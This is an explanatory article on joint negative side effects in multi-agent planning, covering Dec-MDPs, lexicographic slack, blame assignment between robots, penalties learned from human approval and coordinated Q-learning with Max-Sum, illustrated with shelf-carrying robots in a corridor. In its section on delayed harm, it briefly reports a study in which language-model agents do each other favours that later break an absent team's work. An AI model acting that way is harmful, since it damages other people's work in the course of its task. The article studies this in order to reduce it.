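# Joint negative side effects and blame assignment in multi-agent planning

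## What joint side effects are and what blame means here

A robot that plans its own actions uses a model of where it can go, what each move is likely to do and what counts as success. Any such model is incomplete. Researchers call an undesirable effect of an agent's behaviour a negative side effect when the agent's model or objective omits it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of an autonomous car that optimises travel time by driving fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. The work they surveyed dealt with single agents, and they listed side effects in groups of agents as an open question. They wrote that part of the difficulty is identifying which agent's actions produced an effect when the feedback covers only the agents' joint behaviour.

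A joint side effect is a negative side effect that comes from the agents' combined behaviour, and none (or almost none) of it would occur if each agent acted alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that move shelves between two locations. One robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the corridor for the people who work there. Each robot does its own job well, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Blame assignment turns a shared harm like this into a number for each agent, usually so that each agent can account for it when planning.

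### Congestion, interaction and cumulative damage

Congestion means too many agents in one place at one time. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) uses a test environment in which robots paint large surfaces in a space with narrow corridors. There is no penalty for one robot in a corridor, but when more than one enters, the penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. The penalty is the same whichever robots are involved.

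Agents can cause a joint side effect without crowding together. In the other environment that Choudhury and colleagues used, each robot pushes a box around its own separate area. On some floor surfaces, neighbouring robots that push at the same time make a loud noise, which carries a penalty of 10. The harm comes from the combination of actions, since pushing alone or next to an idle robot is harmless.

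Cumulative damage builds up from many small contributions. Suppose a floor coating can stand 100 crossings a day, and three robots each cross it 40 times. Any one of them alone would do no harm, but their 120 crossings together wear the floor out. Because the damage depends on the total, a model of it needs a running count of crossings as part of the state. Without a threshold, if every crossing did the same small harm whatever the other robots did, the total harm would be a sum. Each robot could then account for its own part in its own model, and there would be no joint blame to divide.

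The planning literature has mostly dealt with congestion and interaction. Choudhury and colleagues mention the cumulative effects of joint operation as something an agent's model may leave out. But they assume that side effects result immediately from what the agents do together in a state, which excludes slow wear. Rustagi and Saisubramanian make the penalty depend on features of the current joint state that agents can change. A wear counter could be such a feature, though none of their three test domains has one.

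### Why agents can often plan alone, and what a joint penalty does to that

The standard model for a single agent planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

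A decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, extends this to several agents who share one overall reward while each chooses its own actions. The joint state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists every agent's local state, the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists every agent's action, and a joint policy gives each agent a policy. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses a definition in which the agents' combined observations determine the whole state, although no single agent need know all of it. In its running example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and the two pairs of coordinates make up the entire state.

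Solving a Dec-MDP is very hard in general. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents, which rules out any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Polynomial algorithms do exist for ordinary MDPs. So it pays to look for cases in which a Dec-MDP falls apart into ordinary MDPs, and two conditions do most of the work:

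$$P(s_i' \mid s, a, s_{-i}') = P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i) \quad \text{(transition independence)}$$

$$R(s, a, s') = \sum_i R_i(s_i, a_i, s_i') \quad \text{(reward independence)}$$

Here $s_i'$ is agent $i$'s next local state and $s_{-i}'$ is the next local states of all the others. Transition independence means an agent's next local state depends only on its current local state and its own action. Reward independence means the total reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one agent. (Becker and colleagues allow any combination in which raising one agent's part never lowers the total; the sum is the simplest.) Becker and colleagues also require that each agent fully observes its own local state and that its observations do not depend on the other agents.

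When all of this holds, $n$ agents can solve $n$ separate MDPs and the combined result is optimal for the group. For three robots with 100 local states and 5 actions each, this replaces a joint problem of a million states and 125 joint actions with three problems of 100 states and 5 actions each.

Whether transition independence holds depends partly on how coarsely the model divides space. Becker and colleagues assume it for reconnaissance drones because each grid square represents a mile of airspace, so the drones cannot get in each other's way. Goldman and Zilberstein show that it fails when two rovers push the same obstacle from opposite sides. It is a fairly strong assumption for shelf-carrying robots in a narrow corridor. It means that robots sharing the corridor do not impede each other, and that the crowding affects only people trying to get past.

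A joint penalty breaks reward independence but leaves transition independence intact. Suppose two robots incur a penalty of 10 when both are in the corridor and 0 otherwise. This penalty cannot be written as $f_A + f_B$, where each function depends only on one robot's own position. The penalty is 0 when only one robot is in the corridor, so $f_A(\text{in}) + f_B(\text{out}) = 0$ and $f_A(\text{out}) + f_B(\text{in}) = 0$. It is also 0 when the corridor is empty, so $f_A(\text{out}) + f_B(\text{out}) = 0$. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $f_A(\text{in}) + f_B(\text{in}) = 0$, but the penalty with both robots in the corridor is 10.

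Robot A cannot work out the penalty for its own move without knowing what B will do. If B is in the corridor 30 per cent of the time, A's expected penalty for entering at a random moment is 3. If B replans and stays away, the penalty is zero. Each robot's best policy depends on the other's, and if both cautiously plan around each other, both may take a long detour past an empty corridor.

Becker and colleagues had already studied the same structure in a problem that involved no harm. Their planetary rovers move independently, but two rovers that examine the same site collect redundant data, so their combined data is worth less than the sum of its separate values. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) describes the same structure in robot navigation, where each robot controls only its own motion but congestion and collision terms in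 the reward depend on the whole group. The two main planning papers on side effects handle this structure differently. Choudhury and colleagues keep the penalty joint and have neighbouring agents coordinate, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian split it into local penalties so that each agent can go back to planning alone.

### Putting the task first

Both papers rank the agents' assigned tasks above avoiding side effects. They use lexicographic planning, which optimises one objective first and then improves a second only as far as the first allows. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first. When the ordering is strict, the second objective has very little influence because it can only break exact ties.

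Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the ordering with slack, the loss on the first objective that an agent may accept in order to improve the second. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected total task reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does the best it can for the task. When the agent turns to its second objective, it may choose only from

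$$A_2(s) = \{\, a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta \,\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta .$$

The slack $\delta$ is the total loss the agent is allowed, and $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ is the loss it is allowed in a single step. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the total loss within the slack even in the worst case, where the agent loses $\eta$ at every step forever. Its total loss is then $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. Wray and colleagues proved that the loss stays within this bound from every state.

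For example, if $\delta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $\eta = 1$. A robot carrying a large shelf stands at a junction with three routes that take the same time but use different amounts of battery. $Q_1$ is 100 for the corridor, 99.5 for a side aisle and 97 for a ramp. The set keeps only routes within $\eta$ of the best value, so it includes the corridor and the aisle but not the ramp. If the corridor then carries a penalty, the robot takes the aisle.

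If the aisle is closed, the corridor is the only permitted action left, so the robot blocks it, even though a single trip over the ramp would have used 3 of the 10 points of slack. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) points out that methods based on this formula restrict the actions too much and that their results can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The guarantee that Wray and colleagues proved limits the loss on the task but does not cover how far the harm falls. Miura and colleagues instead apply the slack once, to the total expected cost from the starting state. They also show that the best policy may have to be random. In their example, one route has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that must make a fixed choice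 has a second cost of 1, while an agent that takes the other route 30 per cent of the time lowers the expected second cost to 0.7.

One could avoid all this by subtracting a weighted penalty from the task reward, but someone must then choose the weight, which Wray and colleagues consider too onerous in many practical problems. There is also a theoretical objection. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent the preferences in an MDP, so the reward needs two dimensions.

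### What the two planning papers assume

Putting the task first is reasonable only when the harm is tolerable. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that this ordering does not suit safety-critical consequences, and Choudhury and colleagues assume that side effects are "undesirable but not catastrophic". Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that side effects are undesirable but do not hinder the agents from completing their tasks. A terrible harm could meet that condition, but their method roughly presupposes that the harm is tolerable, since they accept that some may remain even after every agent has replanned, because the tasks take priority.

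The papers agree more closely that agents acting in isolation cause no harm (Rustagi and Saisubramanian add "or negligible") and that the agents do not know beforehand that their joint behaviour is harmful. They find out only through an external penalty, which comes from either human feedback or a supplied model. Choudhury and colleagues add that each side effect is immediate and is caused by a group of agents much smaller than the whole team.

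The isolation condition separates harm that a robot causes on its own from harm that several robots cause together. For example, if a robot leaks oil wherever it goes and also helps to block corridors, the leak should be included in that robot's own model before dividing blame for the blockage.

### Three robots in a corridor

Robots A, B and C carry shelves through one narrow corridor. The joint penalty, which measures the harm they cause together, is 10 when two or more large shelves are in the corridor at once and 0 otherwise.

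| | A carries | B carries | C carries | Joint penalty with all three in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | large shelf | large shelf | small shelf | 10 |
| Case two | large shelf | large shelf | large shelf | 10 |

The flat penalty of 10 is a simplification. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments, the penalty rises with the number of robots, but more and more slowly.

In case one, giving either A or B a small shelf reduces the penalty to 0, while changing C's shelf does not reduce it. In case two, giving any one robot a small shelf leaves the penalty at 10, because two large shelves remain. The three robots plainly caused the blockage together, but no single robot could have prevented it by carrying a small shelf. Two of them would have to change shelves to clear the corridor.

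### Three questions under one word

"Blame" covers at least three questions about such a corridor, and an answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

Blame is used here to set each agent's local penalty, which is the part of the joint penalty that the agent can use when it plans alone. An agent's share of the blame need not reflect moral fault. A good split leads the agents to new plans that do less harm without setting back their tasks too much. Suppose that in case one A has an easy detour and B has none. Giving A the full penalty of 10 and B nothing would then produce a good plan, in which A goes round and B goes through, even though the split would be absurd as an account of who blocked the corridor.

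An investigator wants to know whose actions caused a particular event. The answer has to fit what happened, regardless of what the robots do next. In case one, A and B are equally responsible. The usual method is a counterfactual, a calculation of what would have happened if some agent's state, action or policy had been different. *AUDITA* (2026), a study of auditing in multi-agent systems, includes a benchmark of incidents in a deterministic multi-robot facility. Each incident can be re-run exactly under changed conditions to establish the true responsibility for it. The study scores an auditing method by the distance between the responsibility it reports and the true profile. An investigator can also use a degree of responsibility, a score from 0 to 1 for how close an agent's actions came to being decisive.

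A court or a warehouse manager may also ask who was at fault given what they knew. Blameworthiness is a score that accounts for what an agent or group believed and what it would have had to give up to avoid the harm. Under the assumptions of the planning papers, neither A nor B was at fault in a first run of case one, because neither had any information that two large shelves in a corridor were a problem. Both still caused the blockage, and a planner has good reason to penalize at least one of them. Now suppose that an operator tells B about the rule and the message never reaches A. If both drive in again, and B had an easy way round, both still cause the blockage but only B is at fault.

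## Measuring the joint harm as a penalty

The robots' models don't represent people who need to get past, so someone has to supply the penalty for a blocked corridor, and do so for a huge number of joint states, most of which nobody will ever see.

### A central monitor

Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a metareasoner, a central program that supervises the robots' planning. Each robot first plans its own task alone. The metareasoner's monitor then calculates a joint penalty, which scores the harm the robots' policies would cause together. If the penalty exceeds a preset tolerance, the blame resolver splits it into a local penalty for each robot, and the robots replan. The experiments used a tolerance of zero, so any harm triggered replanning.

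All of this happens offline, so the robots don't have to negotiate with each other in the corridor. But the monitor needs a model of the harm, and in their experiments Rustagi and Saisubramanian supplied it as a formula of their own. The monitor can therefore predict that a set of policies will block a corridor, but a person has to specify that people mind a blocked corridor. The experiments show how well the method works once somebody has measured the harm correctly, and measuring it may be the harder part in a real warehouse.

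### Which features the penalty depends on

Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe a joint state by its features, which they sort into three types:

- **Local features** belong to one agent, whose actions control them. A robot's position is an example.
- **Static global features** affect every agent, but no agent can change them. For underwater robots, ocean currents are an example.
- **Dynamic global features** describe the shared environment, and agents can change them. In the warehouse, these include the sizes and locations of the shelves that the robots move.

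The penalty depends only on the dynamic global features, so $R_N(s) = \Omega(\vec f_{gd})$. Two joint states with the same dynamic global features get the same penalty, even if they differ in other ways. This keeps the later blame calculation focused on features that matter to the harm, such as the size of A's shelf. According to the paper, the framework could also handle penalties that depend on joint states and actions.

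In practice, the feature types overlap. A robot's position is a local feature and a shelf's location is a dynamic global one, but a robot carrying a shelf shares its location. A penalty for blocking a corridor has to use the shelf's location, so the robot's position affects the penalty even though it is a local feature.

### A logarithmic penalty

For their three test domains, Rustagi and Saisubramanian use

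$$R_N(s) = \sum_{d} \sum_{k \in d} \beta_k \,\log(\alpha_d N_k + 1).$$

Here $d$ runs over the dynamic global features, $k$ runs over the values of each feature, and $N_k$ is the number of agents with value $k$ in the joint state. The factor $\beta_k$ sets how serious value $k$ is, so a large shelf can have a higher $\beta$ than a small one. The factor $\alpha_d$ sets how sensitive the penalty is to additional agents.

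They chose a logarithm because they expected the harm to level off. Ten robots already block a corridor, and an eleventh makes little difference.

The values in the following table are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. The table counts only the large shelves in one corridor and uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and natural logarithms. The last two columns show alternative penalties that are zero for one robot.

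| Large shelves in the corridor | Printed formula, $10\ln(N+1)$ | Threshold penalty | Shifted logarithm, $10\ln N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 10 | 11.0 |

The printed formula gives one robot alone a penalty of 6.9, which is 63 per cent of the penalty for two robots and half the penalty for three. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that agents acting alone do no harm or a negligible amount. A higher tolerance would not fix the problem, because the tolerance only determines whether replanning starts and does not change the penalties that the formula then assigns.

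The formula also gives a lower total penalty when the robots crowd the corridor than when they take turns. Suppose each of three robots spends one step in the corridor. The total is 13.9 if they all go through together, and three times 6.9, or about 20.8, if they go one at a time. A planner that minimised this total would send them through together, causing the blockage that the penalty is supposed to prevent. The same happens with any penalty that is zero for an empty corridor and adds less for each further robot.

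Both alternatives in the table remove this problem, since robots that go one at a time incur no penalty. They differ when the corridor is crowded. Going from three large shelves to two lowers the shifted logarithm penalty from 11.0 to 6.9 but leaves the threshold penalty unchanged, as in case two. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that their algorithm works with any penalty function, so either could replace the printed one.

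In the formula, $N_k$ counts every agent with a given feature value in the joint state, but the harm described depends on how many robots carry shelves in the same corridor. The feature must therefore record something like "a large shelf in corridor 3". Otherwise, three robots carrying shelves in three different corridors would incur the penalty for a blockage.

### Adding up penalties over small groups

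Choudhury and colleagues make the penalty depend on what the agents do as well as on the state, and they build it out of smaller penalties:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l, a_l).$$

Each $l$ is a small group of agents that can cause harm together, and $s_l$ and $a_l$ are that group's states and actions. In the box-pushing environment, the noise that two neighbouring robots make together has its own term, which does not include a robot at the far end of the building.

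This greatly reduces the number of penalty values to store and learn. With 100 states and 5 actions per robot, a table for one pair has $500^2$, or 250,000, entries. Ten robots in a row form nine neighbouring pairs, which need 2.25 million entries, while a single table for all ten would need about $10^{27}$. The agents in each group then use coordinated Q-learning to choose actions together.

The size of the groups limits which harms the sum can represent. If each pair of large shelves in the corridor adds 10 to the penalty, the penalty is 10 in case one and 30 in case two, because three robots make three pairs. Ten robots make 45 pairs and a penalty of 450. This sum grows faster with each added robot, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula levels off. To keep the penalty at 10 in case two, the sum needs a term for all three robots, which takes a table of 125 million entries.

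Choudhury and colleagues also assume that the groups are known in advance. This is reasonable in their experiments, where each robot has its own area, so its neighbours stay the same. But robots that carry shelves around a warehouse might meet in any corridor, so almost every pair would need a term. Choudhury and colleagues leave harms from changing groups to future work.

### Learning the penalty from human approval

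A designer who cannot write down the penalty can ask people to judge examples. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, a person sees a joint state and a joint action and approves or disapproves. Approval sets the penalty for that example to zero, and disapproval sets it to a positive number that depends on the problem. A yes-or-no answer alone does not distinguish mild harm from severe harm, so in their painting environment, for instance, someone still has to supply the higher penalty for congestion near a person.

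They compared two ways of choosing the examples. Random queries draw joint states and actions at random from the whole space, without repeats. Trajectory queries show the person what the agents do when they follow their original task policies with occasional random actions. These cover only situations the agents reach, which saves effort, but consecutive steps are similar, so they give less varied information.

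Either way, the person can judge only a small part of the joint space, so a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the penalty for the rest. The agents then use this estimate to learn new policies in a simulator.

The experiments used five agents in each environment. In box-pushing, the results from random queries improved as the number of queries rose and came close to those with a perfect model of the harm. The results from trajectory queries fluctuated rather than improving steadily. Choudhury and colleagues explain that these queries covered only behaviour close to the original policies, so the forest generalised poorly to joint states and actions it had not seen. Replanning is meant to change the agents' behaviour, so once two robots no longer push at the same time, they may end up in joint states and actions that nobody has judged.

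In the painting environment, random queries did better than trajectory queries at first. With more queries, the two methods performed equally well, and both removed about half of the side effects. Trajectory queries are therefore not always a bad choice, but results from two small simulated environments are not enough to tell when they are safe to use.

Choudhury and colleagues assume perfect, noise-free feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues had already warned that feedback may be biased, delayed or both. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a wider range of feedback, both explicit and implicit, to learn to avoid side effects, though its tests were also in simulation.

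*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which eight people rated an agent's trajectories. Unlike simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to trajectories that scored similarly under the environment's own reward. That variation may be partly noise and partly a real preference that the reward leaves out. The paper's reward-learning method still worked with these ratings. The paper also cites a review of preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

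In the corridor example, random mistakes would matter less than consistent ones. If one worker approves a blocked corridor by accident, similar examples in the forest's training data can outweigh that answer. But if every worker who answers is on a shift that never uses the corridor, the forest will learn that blocking it is harmless.

### Damage that builds up

Both penalties depend only on the present. That works for a blocked corridor, which clears when the robots leave, but it works less well for damage that accumulates. In one of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's test domains, underwater robots collect chemical samples, and their residue may damage a coral when several of them are near it at once. The penalty is the same at every step while the robots stay in that arrangement. Its sum over time can represent damage at a steady rate, but not a coral that dies only at the tenth exposure.

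To represent such a threshold, the state needs a running count, as with the floor coating that can stand 100 crossings a day. Let $w_t$ be the number of crossings so far, and let $c_i$ be 1 if robot $i$ crosses in the current step and 0 otherwise. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + c_A + c_B + c_C,$$

and the penalty falls due when $w$ first passes 100. With this counter in the state, the current state and joint action are again enough to determine the penalty.

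The counter, however, breaks transition independence. Robot A needs to know $w$ to decide whether to cross, so $w$ has to be part of A's local state. Suppose $w$ is 98 and A crosses. A's next reading is 99 if B and C stay away, and 101 if they both cross too. A's next local state therefore depends on what B and C do, as well as on A's own state and action. The corridor penalty did not link the robots' transitions in this way. With a shared counter, A could not plan as if it were alone even if it had its own local penalty.

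Rustagi and Saisubramanian include dynamic global features in each agent's state, and these could cover floor wear. This causes no trouble in their warehouse, where each robot handles its own assigned shelf. But every robot that crosses the floor would change the same wear counter.

Each robot could instead count only its own crossings. A's count then depends only on A, which restores transition independence, and the penalty becomes a joint function of the three counts. But no robot can see the total any more, so after 30 crossings of its own, A cannot tell whether the floor has had 30 crossings or 110. The penalty also depends on every robot that uses the floor, so it no longer divides into separate penalties for the small groups that Choudhury and colleagues rely on. And a single crossing still triggers the penalty, although 100 earlier ones contributed equally, which makes the blame hard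 to divide.

Adding memory makes planning harder even for a single agent. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) study harms that depend on a whole trajectory, such as a car splashing pedestrians often rather than once. They note that adding the relevant history to the state may make the main task intractable, so they instead learn a finite state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. At each step, the controller takes in a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the car is driving fast, and moves to another node. At the end of the trip, it predicts no harm, mild harm or severe harm. The planner adds only the current node to the state, so an eight-node controller multiplies the number of states by eight.

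In one test, a robot pushes a box across a room with a rug. The harm is mild if the robot dirties up to 25 per cent of the rug and severe if it dirties more. An eight-node controller, learned from 75 labelled trajectories, classified 91 per cent of 305 new ones correctly. When the robot could give up 20 per cent of its task performance, planning with this controller avoided all harm in simulation. At 15 per cent, the planner found no solution. With a lexicographic method that assessed harm one step at a time, the robot still dirtied the rug in nearly every run, partly because the method divided the allowed performance loss across the steps and left too little for each.

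These results are for one agent. With three robots on the same floor, the controller would have to read what all of them did. Its current node would then be a shared variable like $w$ and would break transition independence in the same way.

### Learning delayed harm from a single verdict

A manager who finds the floor worn out in the evening can tell that the day went badly, but not which crossing exceeded the limit. In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) trained a model on similar information, with one category label for each whole trajectory. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) go further and turn an accept-or-reject label into a cost for each step, without knowing how the damage accumulates or what the limit is.

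TraCeS estimates the probability that a trajectory has not yet broken the limit, and writes it as a product with one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{limit not yet broken}) = \prod_t \hat P_t^{\Delta}, \qquad \tilde C_t = -\log \hat P_t^{\Delta}.$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and is the ratio of that probability after step $t$ to its value before. For example, if a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor is one third and its cost $\tilde C_t$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which standard methods for planning under a cost limit can use.

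Low, Gong and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on the total cost, and the average cost stayed below the limit on all of them. For a simulated hopping robot, the average cost was 17.1 after about 3,000 labelled trajectories, compared with 284 after 6,000 for a simpler method that also knew neither the cost nor the limit. Safety somewhat reduced task performance, and in another environment the reward was about a fifth lower than that of a method that knew the true cost. TraCeS also did better than two alternatives in a small test with 100 human-labelled trajectories per run.

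The method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation. This suits a floor that nobody repairs during the day, but not a corridor that clears again. The learned costs tend to peak near the step at which the hidden total passes the limit. For the floor coating, this would put much of the cost around the 101st crossing, although each of the first 100 did just as much damage. That may be good enough for a planner that only needs to stay under the limit, but it is a poor measure of each crossing's contribution. Low, Gong and Kumar say that the learned costs need not match the true ones. Their experiments involve single agents, so a joint version would still have to divide each step's cost among the robots that acted in it.

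*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies delayed harm in a setting with several agents. In its experiments, language-model agents do each other favours that can later break an absent team's work. An explicit penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among the favours that tested for it. But the agents also did fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents who asked for them fell by the same margin. The study also tested an automatic check that reports errors further downstream, and the results suggest that this lets agents keep helping in safer ways. One version of the check uses a counterfactual to identify the exact code that broke the other team's tests, so the agents learn what caused the harm as well as that it occurred.

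## Planning together without splitting the penalty

Robots that plan together don't need to divide the blame. A planner that chooses every robot's action can compare joint plans by their joint penalty, regardless of which robot causes the harm. Blame assignment becomes useful when the robots have to plan separately, so its value depends on the limits of joint planning.

### One planner for all the robots

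In case two, all three robots carry large shelves. If they reach the corridor at the same time and each can enter, wait or go round, there are 27 joint actions. Seven of them put two or more shelves in the corridor, and the other 20 incur no penalty. If the slack allows it, a central planner can pick whichever of those 20 delays the deliveries least, perhaps sending A through while B and C wait.

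The joint planning problem grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with 5 actions each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint actions. If each robot also has 100 local states, there are $10^{20}$ joint states, and the planner needs a decision for each. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) treats this exponential growth as one of two fundamental challenges for agents that learn together under safety constraints.

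A central plan also depends on the joint state while the robots are working. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a centralised system as one where all agents communicate with a control centre, which decides who must coordinate with whom. This is manageable for three robots in one building, but a large team needs a way to ignore the robots that don't matter to a given decision.

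### Coordinated lexicographic Q-learning

Choudhury and colleagues limit coordination to neighbours. Their method extends Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of Q-values (estimates like the $Q_1$ defined earlier) and updates them after every step.

The method starts from an interaction graph, which has a node for each agent and a link for each group of agents that can cause harm together. A link can join more than two agents. In case one, a link joins A and B, while C has no links, so it can plan alone. In case two, a single link joins all three.

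Each robot independently learns the Q-values for its own task. At every step, it uses them to remove the actions that the slack doesn't allow, then sends its neighbours a list of the remaining actions.

The Q-values for harm belong to the groups. Each group picks one member, possibly at random, as its delegate, and the other members send the delegate their states and actions. The delegate stores the table $Q_l(s_l, a_l)$ for group $l$ and updates it after each step:

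$$Q_l(s_l,a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l,a_l) + \alpha\,[\,r_l + \gamma\, Q_l(s_l', a_l^*)\,].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_l$ is the penalty the group incurred, $s_l'$ is the group's next state and $a_l^*$ is the group's part of the best joint action in that state. If penalties count as negative rewards, higher values mean less harm. For example, suppose the old value is $-4$, the group incurs a penalty of 10 and the next state has a value of $-2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the new value is $0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-10 - 1.9) = -4.79$.

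A group cannot work out $a_l^*$ by itself, because its members may belong to other groups too. All the agents therefore solve

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_l Q_l(s_l, a_l),$$

with each agent restricted to the actions it has kept. This is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which agents set their own variables to maximise a sum of local terms. Choudhury and colleagues solve it with Max-Sum, an algorithm that works by passing messages between neighbours. For each action the receiver might take, a message gives the best total that the sender's side of the graph could then achieve.

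Three box-pushing robots are in a row. This example counts only immediate noise, with a penalty of 10 for each neighbouring pair that pushes at the same time. The left robot is running late, so its slack permits only pushing. The other two can push or wait.

- The left robot's message to the middle one is $-10$ for pushing and 0 for waiting.
- The right robot's message to the middle one is 0 for both, since it could wait if the middle robot pushed.
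- The middle robot adds these up, gets $-10$ for pushing and 0 for waiting, and waits.
- Its message to the right robot is 0 for both actions, so the right robot is free to push.

If the middle robot had considered only its right-hand neighbour, it might have pushed while that neighbour waited and made a noise with the left robot instead. The right robot's two actions tie at 0, so it may wait for no reason unless it has a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the action that is better for its own task.

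For ten robots in a row with 5 actions each, every message requires 25 comparisons. Sending one message each way along the nine links takes 450 comparisons, while a central planner would have nearly 10 million joint actions to check. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses Max-Sum, notes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum when the graph is a tree, which has no loops. If the graph has loops, the messages may never settle.

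The Q-values are also approximate. The immediate penalty is assumed to be a sum over groups, but future harm does not separate exactly by group. Whether the left and middle robots make a noise later depends on what the middle robot does, which depends on where the right robot is. The table for the left and middle robots leaves out this dependence. Choudhury and colleagues give no bound on the resulting error.

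After they finish learning, the robots still have to coordinate at every step by observing each other's states, pruning their actions and running Max-Sum again. But they never need each other's models of tasks or movements, which Choudhury and colleagues consider an advantage for privacy.

### Results with four to seven robots

Choudhury and colleagues compared this method with two others in which the robots do not coordinate. One splits each group's penalty equally among its members, and each robot learns from its own share. The other assumes an oracle that supplies an individual penalty for each robot. Choudhury and colleagues say such an oracle would be hard to derive in practice because the harm comes mainly from the robots' interaction.

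With six box-pushing robots, coordinated learning removed about 60 per cent of the side effects and the equal split about 50 per cent. The robots' tasks kept at least about 90 per cent of their original value. With five painting robots, coordinated learning tended to do better than the equal split only when the robots were allowed to give up more than 40 per cent of their task's value, although they actually gave up less than 5 per cent.

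Another experiment varied the number of box-pushing robots and allowed each robot a slack of 100 per cent. Coordinated learning removed the most side effects in every problem. Its best result was a 90 per cent reduction, with seven robots. The table shows how much of their task value the robots gave up on average.

| Robots | Area per robot | Coordinated | Equal split | Oracle individual penalty |
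|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 5 | 4.06% | 6.63% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 7.25% | 7.45% | 5.23% |
| 6 | 5 × 5 | 2.57% | 9.47% | 3.65% |
| 7 | 7 × 7 | 35.91% | 45.65% | 26.36% |

To achieve the 90 per cent reduction, the seven robots gave up more than a third of their task value on average, and one gave up 45 per cent. The method includes no test of whether the reduction justifies this loss. Once a robot has pruned its actions, it chooses the least harmful of those that remain, regardless of their effect on the task, so it will accept a long delay to prevent a single noise. With a slack of 100 per cent, the only remaining limit was the rule that spreads the slack over the steps.

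That rule allows larger losses on longer trips. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Choudhury and colleagues used, a robot can lose up to 40 per cent of its slack in 10 steps and up to 64 per cent in 20. The seven-robot problem had larger areas, so the robots probably had further to go, which may partly explain why all three methods had much higher costs there. But the number of robots and the size of the areas changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. For the same reason, the rise from 60 to 90 per cent is not evidence that the method works better in larger teams.

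The oracle's results count against replacing the joint penalty with individual ones. The oracle usually reduced task performance least, but it removed fewer side effects than either of the other methods. An individual penalty for pushing cannot depend on whether the neighbour is pushing too. However, Choudhury and colleagues give no formula for their oracle, so a better individual penalty might have done well.

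### What an equal split gets wrong

If the three corridor robots split the penalty of 10 equally in case one, each receives 3.33, including C, whose small shelf has nothing to do with the blockage. C might then take a detour that helps nobody. Splitting the penalty between only A and B, at 5 each, avoids this mistake.

But the equal split gives A and B the same reason to stay out of the corridor. If both have a detour within their slack, both may take it and leave the corridor empty. In all four box-pushing problems, the equal split reduced task value more than coordination did and removed less harm. The losses were also uneven: with four robots, one lost 21.64 per cent of its task value while two others lost less than 1 per cent.

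After pruning, a robot only compares penalties with one another, so halving all of them doesn't change its choice. If every group is a pair, an equal split therefore leads to the same choices as assigning each robot the full penalty. The poor results for box-pushing probably come more from the lack of coordination than from the size of each robot's share.

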